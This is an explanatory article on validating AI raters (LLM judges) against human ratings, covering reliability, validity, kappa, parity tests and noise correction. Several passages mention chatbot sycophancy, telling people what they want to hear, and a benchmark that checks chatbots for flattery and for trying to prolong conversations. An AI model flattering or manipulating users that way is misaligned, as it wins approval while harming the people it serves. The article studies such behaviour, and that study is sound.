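# Validating AI raters when human judgment is an imperfect benchmark

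## What an AI rater is and what it means for one to be valid

An AI rater is a language model that scores or compares items, such as essays, summaries, code or chatbot replies, in place of a person. The term also covers the model's prompt, the rubric (the written criteria) and the scale on which it answers. Researchers more often call it an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers use AI raters because human rating is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, many of which count the overlap between a text and a reference answer, miss qualities such as usefulness. Validation means finding out whether the ratings mean what their users think they mean. The usual method is to compare them with ratings from people, which works to the extent that the people are right.

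### What an AI rater does

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI raters in software engineering, describes the rater as a function. Its inputs are the type of evaluation, the criteria, one or more items to evaluate and, optionally, a reference such as a correct solution. Its output is a score, a ranking or a choice of the best candidate, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

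In pointwise scoring, the model receives one item and scores it. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt for a rating from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", with the reasoning before the number. In pairwise comparison, the model receives two responses to the same question and picks the better one, so the result can't show whether both are bad. Pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise scoring is important when the level of quality itself matters, as in grading or feedback to students.

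A rubric can break one large judgment into several small ones. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. The model answered yes or no to whether each claim was present. Zhu had assembled the answers from known parts and so knew every correct verdict. In the 180 answers with usable output, the model got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, nearly always by being too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A check this clean requires answers built for the purpose, and nobody can write relationship advice whose effect on the reader's life is known in advance.

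AI raters are mainly used to evaluate models, improve models and label data (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). Evaluation is the oldest of these uses. In software engineering alone, He and colleagues found 42 studies that used AI raters, 26 of them from the first eight months of 2025. Labels can also be used to filter items, as when a platform blocks messages marked as harmful or a company holds back chatbot replies that score below a pass mark. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety assessments often reduce harm to a yes-or-no question, and that automated moderation tools have known biases against Black and queer online communities.

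The third kind of work is training, where the rating becomes a reward, a number that training adjusts the model to increase. In one condition of the experiments in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini graded each reply on a short ordered scale, and the researchers converted the grade directly into a reward. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports growing interest in rubrics for this purpose because they help to train models in domains where verification is otherwise difficult. Faulty ratings in training change how the model behaves, rather than just misreporting its performance as they would in an evaluation.

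### The advice rater

The advice rater is an invented example of an AI rater. People write to a chatbot about their relationships, for instance about a partner who has gone cold, a sister who no longer answers, or whether to move out. The advice rater takes the message and the reply and scores, from 0 to 10, how much better off the reply will leave the person a year later. A company might use the scores to choose between two chatbots, hold back harmful replies or train the next model.

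Nobody can check right away whether a 7 from the advice rater is correct, because the year has to pass first. Even then, nobody can observe how the year would have gone after a different reply. Jobs, illnesses and the partner's own decisions will also have affected it, probably more than one conversation did. "Better off" can't be measured directly either, so somebody has to ask the person, and the answer is another judgment. Some measures are available on the day of the conversation, such as a thumbs-up, the conversation's length, or the opinion of a counsellor who reads the exchange. Each may be related to how the year turns out, but nobody can know how strongly without the later outcomes.

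### Reliability and validity

"Better off a year later" is a construct, the quality that the ratings are meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the word for things that people can't measure directly and have to infer from what they can observe, such as socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness. Checking the advice rater against people requires reference labels, which are human ratings of the same replies or some combination of those ratings, such as the average or the majority vote.

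Reliability is how consistent ratings are when the same rater, or another one, rates the same items again. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a rating as a measure of the construct for a stated use. Jacobs and Wallach quote a shorter version, in which reliability is the question "can it be repeated?" and validity is the question "is it right?"

A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high shows the difference between reliability and validity. A person who weighs 70 kg steps on it three times and gets 75.0, 75.1 and 74.9. The readings are highly reliable because they barely vary, but they are all wrong, and taking more of them would not remove the error. Someone who wants to know whether they have lost weight since March can still use the scale, because the 5 kg cancels when they subtract one reading from another. A nurse who used it to set this person's dose by body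 weight would set the dose about 7% too high. The readings are valid for the first purpose but not the second, which is why the definition mentions a stated use. Both purposes require reliability, since neither a change in weight nor a dose could be worked out from readings that jumped by 10 kg each time.

AI raters can have the same defect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, compared raters' average severity, meaning their tendency to score everything lower or higher than others. On one public collection of essays, the two trained human raters of each set differed in severity by 0.7–1.0% of the score range, while the AI raters spread over 15–33%. Such an offset does not change a rater's correlation with human scores, just as the extra 5 kg would not change the correlation with true weight.

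A stable rater can also have a worse fault than an offset, which is failing to respond when the correct answer changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* with a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is unaffected by irrelevant disturbances but also by temperature. They asked seven AI raters whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. With the raters set to comparable levels of stability, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the edits that left the correct answer unchanged, but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that altered it. The experiment covered a single construct and used deliberately small edits, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere, but it shows that stability is poor evidence of sensitivity to changes that matter.

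### The parts of a human rating

Human ratings have errors of their own, and the errors are of different kinds. One way to keep them apart is to write a single rating as a sum:

*X* = *T* + *B* + *R* + *E*

*T* is the true value of the item on the construct. *B* is shared bias, the error that raters make in common on that item. *R* is the rater's own bias, which consists of general severity or leniency and personal reactions to particular items. *E* is noise, the part of the rating that changes when the same person rates the same item again.

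Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book on human judgment, give striking examples of the last two parts. Among judges who received asylum cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Random allocation makes it unlikely that the cases explain such a gap, so most of it belongs to *R*. Software developers who estimated the time for the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71% on average, and that is *E*. (Kahneman and colleagues count both parts as noise, because to the applicant the choice of judge is a lottery; the magazine strategy+business, in *How noisy is your company*, summarises their finer terms as level, pattern and occasion noise.)

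The rater's share can be very large. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of more than 4,000 managers by bosses, peers and subordinates. Only 21–25% of the variance came from the person being rated, according to the later article *selection tests work better than we think they do*. The trained essay raters above did much better, at least on severity, though a gap in severity can't be compared directly with a share of variance.

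Suppose a woman complains to the chatbot that her partner is selfish, and the chatbot warmly takes her side and urges an ultimatum. Suppose also that the reply's true value to her over the coming year is 3 out of 10. Three raters, who know only her account and like the reply's warmth, score it as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Rater | True value | Shared bias | Own bias | Noise | Rating |
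|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | +4 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | +4 | 0 | +1 | 8 |
| Chloe | 3 | +4 | +1 | −1 | 7 |

The average is 7. Thirty more similar raters would settle the average more firmly at 7 but bring it no closer to 3. In general, if the personal errors are independent and centre on zero, the average of *n* ratings approaches *T* + *B*, and the variance of the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the scatter of the holes is visible but nobody can tell whether the cluster is in the right place without seeing the bull's-eye. The disagreement between Ana, Ben and Chloe gives information about *R* and *E* but none about *B*.

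Human benchmarks therefore fail in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

**Noise** is the easiest problem with human ratings to reduce. Collecting more ratings reduces it, and using more raters also reduces the effect of each rater's own bias. AI raters are noisy too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put the same questions to AI raters repeatedly and found that 44.7% of the variance in single scores was noise within a question.

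**Shared bias** remains however many ratings are averaged, and it is hard to demonstrate without knowing the truth. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor with access only to the surface form of answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. People may favour a certain look whatever the content, or better answers may also tend to look that way, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

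**Short-sightedness** arises when people rate how a reply strikes them now, although the question concerns its later effects. It is part of *B* in the sum, since raters who see the reply today but not what happens over the following year will tend to make similar errors. Clearer instructions or fuller information might correct a weakness for warm phrasing, but short-sightedness needs a different remedy, because even a counsellor who knows everything about the exchange has not seen what happens afterwards. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, can win approval in the moment without bringing later benefit.

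**Items with no single right answer** don't fit the sum, because *T* is no longer one number. Two counsellors may rate the same advice about moving out at 3 and at 9 because one gives more weight to security and the other to independence, and both ratings may be defensible. The average, 6, would represent neither counsellor's view. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models the set of answers that a person would stably accept, and separates that set from rater error and from the effect of making people pick only one answer.

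### Why the standard is weakest where the need is greatest

The trouble with human benchmarks can be put as a short argument:

1. Validating a rater requires a standard to compare it with.
2. For qualities such as good advice, the available standard is human judgment.
3. Human judgment is least trustworthy on the questions where an AI rater would be most useful.
4. So comparison with human judgment gives the weakest evidence where people most need evidence.

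Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) showed that early studies of AI raters mostly defended them by showing that their scores correlated with human scores. This defense depends on someone having already validated the human scores, which often had not happened. The same paper cites a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation, which found vague instructions and quality criteria that researchers defined inconsistently or not at all.

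Agreement with an unvalidated standard can even create what Jacobs and Wallach call "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a score used in the American justice system to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts a new arrest as reoffending. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other systems that rely on arrests, and the correlation would obscure that some arrests are mistaken and some crimes lead to no arrest. This is shared error, in which two raters make the same mistake on the same items. Similarly, the bathroom scale could agree with a second one from the same faulty batch when both are wrong.

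The claim most open to dispute is that human judgment is worst where AI raters are most useful. There is good reason to believe it. If a program has adequate tests, one can run them without asking for anyone's opinion of the code. People rely more on opinions when direct checks are scarce because outcomes come late, experts are few or the material is too long to read with care. These conditions also make human raters short-sighted or prone to the same mistakes as one another. But much of the demand for AI raters exists only because human ratings are expensive. A moderation team with a clear policy may judge any single message well but be unable to read ten million of them. Careful human labels on a sample are then a decent standard, so the argument is much weaker there than for the advice rater, where nearly all of it still applies. Even for the advice rater, it limits only the evidence from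 comparison with human ratings, and later outcomes or tests of consistency might add more.

### Two readings of success

How serious the difficulty is depends on what the AI rater is supposed to match. On one view, it should match people. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes approximating human preferences as a key objective of AI raters, and He and colleagues hope for "a genuine surrogate for human evaluation". The target is then *T* + *B*, the rating a large panel would settle on. This is the right target for some purposes. If a firm wants to know which slogan its customers will like, their reaction is the construct, so there is no shared bias to remove.

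On the other reading, the rater should match *T*, what people are trying to judge. Chen and colleagues take this view of overstated scientific claims, treating the correct verdict as a fact about the claim and its evidence, whatever annotators think. They still had to use annotators to establish which verdicts were correct, so this reading does not by itself provide a better standard.

The two readings coincide wherever shared bias is zero, but they are four points apart for the reply that urged an ultimatum. An advice rater that gave this reply a 7 would match the panel exactly and be wrong about how the woman's year went. If it gave a 3 instead, it would be right about her year but four points off in any comparison with the panel, and we could not use the panel's ratings to tell it apart from a rater that had reached 3 by mistake.

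## Agreement with human raters and what the statistics measure

Researchers usually report a single number for how well an AI rater agrees with people. They can choose from several statistics, which can give very different impressions of the same ratings.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the AI rater gives the same label as a person, or as the majority of several people. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose people call 50 of 1,000 chatbot replies harmful. Rater A, an AI rater that never flags anything, agrees with people on the other 950 replies, or 95%. Rater B flags 40 replies, including 20 of the 50 that people called harmful. It misses the other 30 and flags 20 that people did not call harmful, so it also agrees with people on 95% of replies.

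Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if both raters assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For Rater A, *p*ₑ is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For Rater B, *p*ₑ is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.914, so kappa is 0.036 / 0.086, or about 0.42.

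The table adds Rater C, which flags more freely.

| Rater | Flags | Harmful replies caught | Harmful replies missed | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 95.0% | 0.42 |
| C | 90 | 32 | 18 | 58 | 92.4% | 0.42 |

Kappa distinguishes A from B but not B from C, even though B and C make different kinds of error. If a person reviews every flagged reply, C is probably the better choice, because it catches 12 more harmful replies, though it also raises 38 more false alarms. If the platform deletes flagged replies automatically, B may be better. Choosing between them requires recall, the share of harmful replies that the rater catches (40% for B and 64% for C), and precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful (50% and 36%).

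Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If people had called 500 of the 1,000 replies harmful, and an AI rater had also flagged 500 and agreed with them on 95% of the replies, kappa would be 0.90, although that rater would make the same number of errors as A and B. Kappas from different sets of items are therefore hard to compare, and the usual verbal scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", doesn't adjust for this.

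### Ordered scales, larger panels and correlation

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. On the advice rater's scale from 0 to 10, a 6 against a 7 would count as much as a 0 against a 10. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

In weighted kappa, the penalty for a disagreement is the distance between the two scores with linear weights and the distance squared with quadratic weights. Under quadratic weights, a gap of two points therefore carries four times the penalty of a gap of one. The result depends on which weights the researcher chooses. The penalty is the same whichever score is higher, so weighted kappa can't show whether the AI rater's scores are too high or too low.

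Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, report several of these statistics for one set of labels. They used GPT-4o to judge whether chatbots held their position when a user challenged it with a philosophical argument, scoring each reply 0 for holding the position, 1 for giving way in part and 2 for giving way fully. On 152 replies, GPT-4o's score matched a person's exactly in 61.8% of cases and was within one step in 97.4%. Kappa was 0.38, and linear weighted kappa was 0.44. When they merged scores 1 and 2, agreement was 77.6% and kappa was 0.51. The 97.4% is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because two scores on this scale differ by more than one step only when one is 0 and the other is 2.

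Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories or ordered scales. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between ratings of the same item and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the items. But it treats the raters as interchangeable and measures agreement across the whole panel. If ten people and one AI rater score the same replies, alpha could be high even if the AI rater were poor, because most pairs of ratings would be between two people.

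Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely they follow a straight-line relationship, and Spearman's compares only their rank order. A constant offset leaves correlation unchanged, as Section 1 noted, and so does a compressed scale. Correlation is therefore adequate for checking how a rater ranks replies, but not for checking how it applies a pass mark. If people score four replies 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the advice rater scores them 5, 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1. But a company that held back every reply scoring below 5 would hold back two based on the people's scores and none based on the advice rater's.

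None of these statistics depends on whether the human raters are right. Kappa, for example, would be the same if the human and AI labels were swapped.

### The parity argument

A kappa of 0.7 is hard to judge without a comparison, and the usual one is the agreement between people. If two people agree with each other at about 0.7 and the AI rater agrees with people at about 0.7, then by the parity argument the AI rater does the job as well as another person would and can replace one. This argument has force because anyone already willing to rely on one person's rating needs a reason to refuse an equally good substitute that costs much less.

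*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a typical comparison of AI and human raters. Two OpenAI models judged formulas that other models had proposed, and the researchers compared these judgments with the majority labels of five experts, on 135 items per judge. The kappas were 0.82 for scientific validity, 0.84 (quadratically weighted) for structure and 0.77 for whether a model had reproduced a formula from memory. Each fell within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

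This comparison favors the AI rater because a majority label contains less noise than one expert's label. Suppose five people each make independent errors on 10% of evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. Any two of them agree on 82% of the questions, while their majority is right on about 99%. An AI rater that erred independently on 17% of the questions would agree with the majority about 82% of the time. It would seem as accurate as each person despite making nearly twice as many errors. A fair test compares the AI rater and a person with the same standard, which excludes that person's own rating.

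Parity also means little when people hardly agree with each other. In Au and Noronha's study, two people who labelled the same 30 replies reached a kappa of only 0.395 on whether the chatbot had given way. The judge's kappa with people on those replies was between 0.405 and 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that the main source of error is ambiguity in the labels near the boundary, rather than a systematic failure of the judge. That may be right, but careless raters or vague instructions would produce similar figures, and the sample is small.

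*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of the advice rater. This benchmark tests whether chatbots behave socially in ways that could harm users' wellbeing. The researchers took or rewrote its 969 opening messages from real conversations with ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether a chatbot's reply breaks rules against, for example, flattery, claiming human feelings and trying to prolong the conversation. To validate the judge, six members of the research group worked in three pairs, and each pair labelled 30 replies. The judge agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other in 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

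These figures support only the claim that the judge applies this rubric to this mix of replies about as consistently as one of these six people would. Even that claim is imprecise because the sample is small. By a rough calculation, 90 comparisons between people leave an uncertainty of about 0.14 on either side of the 0.76, so the judge could be as good as the annotators or clearly worse. People outside the research group might also interpret the rules differently.

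Agreement also varies between rules, which the pooled figure doesn't show. In a second study, Huang, Zhu and colleagues took 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. Overall kappa was 0.65 between the judge and people, and 0.73 between people. On false claims about having a body, a home or a personal history, the judge agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other (0.95 against 0.90). On flattery, kappa was only 0.44 between the judge and people, against 0.76 between people. Twenty replies per rule give rough estimates, but two judges from other companies also did badly on flattery. A company that used the pooled figure to justify using the judge to check for flattery would be relying mostly on the judge's performance on other rules.

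Even perfect parity would not show whether the replies harm anyone. Huang, Zhu and colleagues state that the benchmark measures behaviours they regard as precursors of harm, and that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time. In the second study, the annotators and the judge also used the same rubric text, so if a rule in it were mistaken, both would apply the mistake and agree.

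Two raters can also have the same rate of agreement but make different kinds of errors. When one person misreads a reply, the next may well read it correctly, so averaging their ratings removes some of the error. An AI rater that is too lenient towards a certain kind of reply may repeat the error every time that kind appears, across millions of conversations. The damage is limited if such a rater replaces one person on a panel of five, but if it replaces all five, there are no human ratings left that would show the error.

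### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the parity argument into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test compares the AI rater and each human rater against the same standard, the rest of the panel.

1. At least three people rate the same sample, typically 50 to 100 items, and the AI rater rates it too.
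2. The researcher sets one person aside and measures, item by item, how close that person and the AI rater each come to the remaining people. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it is the root mean squared distance from theirs, with smaller distances better.
3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the AI rater was at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the AI rater. Ties count towards both.
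4. A paired *t*-test checks whether the AI rater's share exceeds the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the higher cost of human work. If it does so by a statistically significant margin, the AI rater wins against that person.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests, so that on average at most 5% of the declared wins are false. The winning rate is the share of people against whom the AI rater wins, and it passes at 0.5 or more.

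The allowance, ε, means that an AI rater can "win" even if it does somewhat worse than the human it is compared with. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With enough items, an AI rater could win against an expert if it was at least as close as the expert on 80% of items and the expert was at least as close as the AI on 90%. That may be sensible when experts are expensive, but the result then depends on a decision about cost as well as on the measurement.

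The reply from Section 1 that urged an ultimatum shows how the comparison works on one item. Ana, Ben and Chloe scored it 6, 8 and 7, but its true value was 3. The table gives each person's distance from the other two, and the distances of two possible AI raters.

| Person set aside | Scores of the other two | Person's distance | AI rater that scores 7 | AI rater that scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
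| Ana (6) | 8, 7 | 1.58 | 0.71 | 4.53 |
| Ben (8) | 6, 7 | 1.58 | 0.71 | 3.54 |
| Chloe (7) | 6, 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.12 |

The AI rater that scores 7 comes closer than Ana and Ben and ties with Chloe, while the one that gives the correct score does worse than all three. This follows from the test's design. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal AI rater under their test reproduces the panel's majority vote for categories and its mean for numerical scores. The test therefore suits a user who wants the panel's opinion. For a user who wants to know how the woman's year will go, passing the test is evidence of the AI rater's accuracy only to the extent that the panel can predict it.

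Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models, now old, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. But success varied within tasks, which a single verdict per task would have hidden. For example, when the models rated emotional support for queer teenagers, all of them passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine aspects, often those that required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

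Calderon and colleagues propose comparing AI raters with one another by the average advantage probability, which is the share from step 3 averaged over the people. It usually ranked models in much the same order as older statistics did. On SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, it nearly reversed the order. A small Mistral model had the lowest correlation with human scores (0.12) and the highest average advantage probability (0.62), while GPT-4o had the highest correlation (0.54) and a probability of 0.48. They attribute this partly to an uneven spread of scores. A rater that gives nearly everything the most common score will often be close to people's scores without tracking the differences between items, much like Rater A.

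The choice of human annotators also affects the result. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately pick weak annotators so that the model would outperform them, and they ask researchers always to report how well the annotators agreed. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), including all three original authors, present a successor that does not require the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the AI rater's, and checks whether this lowers Krippendorff's alpha too much. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. In simulations, a rater that answered at random could pass when alpha between people was below 0.1, so Omar, Dror and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

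Omar and colleagues found that recent models passed the test in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset under a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. One image dataset came with independent correct labels, which allowed a check of the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The average annotator on this dataset was 94% accurate, so this is good evidence that the test works where people are mostly right. Omar and colleagues describe errors that people and models share as a limitation of every test that relies on human ratings.

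### High agreement with poor detection

In November 2026, a study found AI raters that behaved rather like Rater A. Tang and Qu's *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) covers grammar benchmarks built from minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label for the one that is meant to be acceptable. Some labels don't match what speakers of the language think, so benchmark builders have people check them. Tang and Qu examined whether AI raters could do the checking.

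Their English data were 348 sentence pairs sampled from the BLiMP benchmark, each judged by about 20 crowd workers. For 19 pairs (5.5%), at most half of the workers chose the sentence that BLiMP labels correct. Three AI raters then chose the more natural sentence in each pair. They agreed with the majority of a held-out group of workers on 93.7–95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%). Yet on the pairs where people had rejected the label, the AI raters also rejected it only 9–20% of the time, compared with 47% for a single person. The AI raters nearly always chose the sentence labeled correct, which produces high agreement with people when most labels are right.

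Tang and Qu estimate how many human judges each AI rater is equivalent to. They shuffle the workers who judged each pair and form panels from the first one, the first three and the first five. The remaining 14–16 workers supply the reference labels, and the panels and AI raters try to find the pairs whose label these workers reject. Each panel and AI rater receives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. After 1,000 shuffles, an AI rater's equivalent panel size is the size of the largest panel whose average F1 does not exceed the AI rater's.

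One judge scored 0.239, three scored 0.331 and five scored 0.365. The AI raters that chose between sentences scored 0.148–0.223, so each was equivalent to less than one judge. An "equivalent number of judges" is easy to understand, but its meaning depends on the statistic used to calculate it. If Tang and Qu had used agreement instead, the same AI raters would have been equivalent to more than five judges.

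Having the AI raters score each sentence separately helped only partly. They caught 38–52% of the rejected pairs but raised many more false alarms, and the best of them was equivalent to one judge. The best result on a larger set of 1,693 French pairs was also equivalent to one judge.

The English estimates come from only 19 pairs. The best AI rater scored below the three-judge panel, but the difference was within the margin of error. The result counted as a "weak pass" for Tang and Qu's hypothesis under their preregistered rules. A rejected label is not necessarily wrong, since the workers may have spoken different dialects or found both sentences acceptable. The single judge's 47% could also mislead, because only 16% of that judge's flags were right.

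Tang and Qu found firmer evidence that the AI raters' errors followed a pattern. They gave the English and French pairs to ten other language models. Among pairs whose label people supported, the models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those the main AI rater had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. When Tang and Qu repeated the test in Dutch, with the method fixed beforehand, the gap was 13.4 points. The AI rater tended to reject valid questions that other models got wrong, so a benchmark it had cleaned would make those models look better than they were.

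Tang and Qu recommend reporting how many of the items that people rejected an AI rater also catches, which requires enough such items in the sample. Calderon and colleagues suggest samples of up to 100 items for their test. If 5% of advice replies are harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain about five harmful ones. An AI rater could miss all five and still agree with people on 95% of the sample.

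## Whether human reliability sets a ceiling

Many researchers treat agreement between people as a ceiling on machine performance as well as a point of comparison. On this view, if two people agree on only 68% of items, no machine can agree with either of them more often. The idea is intuitive because it is hard to see what a machine should match when people disagree. A team that holds this view may stop improving an AI rater once it reaches human agreement. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim in well-known papers, university lectures and online posts. They also report that the builders of SimLex-999, a set of word-similarity ratings, went to the expense of collecting new ratings partly because models had reached the supposed ceiling on older sets.

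### Why a machine can exceed human agreement

Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. A perfect machine would agree with either person on 80% of items, because only that person's errors would cause disagreement. A machine with accuracy *a*, whose errors are independent of the person's, agrees with that person on 0.2 + 0.6*a* of items, which exceeds 68% whenever the machine is more accurate than the two people.

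In this example, the ceiling on agreement is 80%, the person's own accuracy, and it holds only if the machine's errors are independent of the person's. A machine that agreed with the person on 90% of items would have to repeat at least half of the person's errors, because the person is wrong on 20% of items and the machine would differ from them on only 10%.

Richie and colleagues used simulated annotators to show that agreement between annotators does not set a ceiling on a model's agreement with them. Each item was a single number, and the higher the number, the more likely each of two annotators was to label the item positive. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, a simple statistical model learned from the labels, and then the model and both annotators labelled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the model's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while the annotators'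 kappa with each other was 0.16. The model did better because it always gave the more probable label, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the less probable one by chance. Since both annotators followed the same rule, the result also applies to one person who labels everything twice, so a model can agree with her more than she agrees with herself.

They then made the task harder by giving the annotators different thresholds, varying their noise, withholding information from the model and adding noise to the model's answers. The model still came out ahead in 46 of 54 combinations. Six of the eight exceptions withheld the most important information from the model, and seven added noise to its answers. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

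The only truth in these simulations is what the annotators tend to say. The simulations disprove a ceiling on agreement, but they can't show that a model is more accurate than people about anything else.

Richie and colleagues cite 20 real systems, from six papers, that have also exceeded the supposed ceiling. A more recent system, in *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality*, rated recordings of lessons. Its agreement with human raters, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.384, compared with 0.326 between the human raters themselves.

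### How noise lowers a correlation

For numerical scores, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how far noise lowers a correlation:

*r*_observed = *r*_true × √(rel_H × rel_M)

Here *r*_true is the correlation we would see if neither set of ratings contained noise, and rel_H and rel_M are the reliabilities of the human and machine ratings. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that would repeat in a second set. For human ratings, a different person usually provides that second set.

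Suppose human reliability is 0.5. One person's ratings then correlate at √0.5, or 0.71, with the average that a very large panel would give, and two people's ratings correlate with each other at 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. Now suppose an AI rater has a reliability of 0.95 and differs from the panel's average only through its own noise. It correlates with that average at √0.95, or 0.97, so the highest correlation it could have with one person is 0.71 × 0.97, or about 0.69. A developer who took 0.5 as the ceiling would stop improving the rater too early, while one who hoped for 0.9 would reject this rater even though perfect reliability would raise its correlation only to 0.71.

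Averaging several people raises the limit. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters who are equally reliable and make independent errors:

rel_*k* = *k* × rel / (1 + (*k* − 1) × rel)

| People averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest observable correlation with the AI rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

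Researchers also use Spearman's formula in reverse, estimating the true correlation between two measures by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four experts each rated the helpfulness of the same 24 counselling sessions. The reliability was 0.53 for one expert and 0.82 for the average of four, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The average correlated at 0.57 with the study's main ratings, for which one expert had scored each session. Correcting for the noise in both sets of ratings raised the estimated correlation to about 0.86.

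The corrected figure of 0.86 assumes that errors in the two sets of ratings are independent, which is doubtful because the same four experts produced both. An expert who misjudged a session once may have misjudged it the same way again, which would make the corrected figure too high. Correction also widens the margin of error, by about 45% when dividing by 0.69. With a small sample or a poor estimate of reliability, the result can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

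Reliability also depends on which items people rate. In another part of the German study, pairs of experts were within one point of each other in 94% of comparisons, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24. The comparisons came from six sessions with similar scores, so the experts had little real variation to agree about. On larger subsets that two experts had rated, reliability was between 0.77 and 0.85. A reliability estimated on one set of items can therefore give a badly wrong correction when applied to another.

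### Which reliability belongs to the AI rater

The correction also requires the AI rater's reliability, which some common statistics don't provide. Zhu tested three of them on the science answers from Section 1, where the correct verdict on every checklist claim was known. These statistics come from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams, and its extensions. They are attractive because they need only one round of scoring and no answer key.

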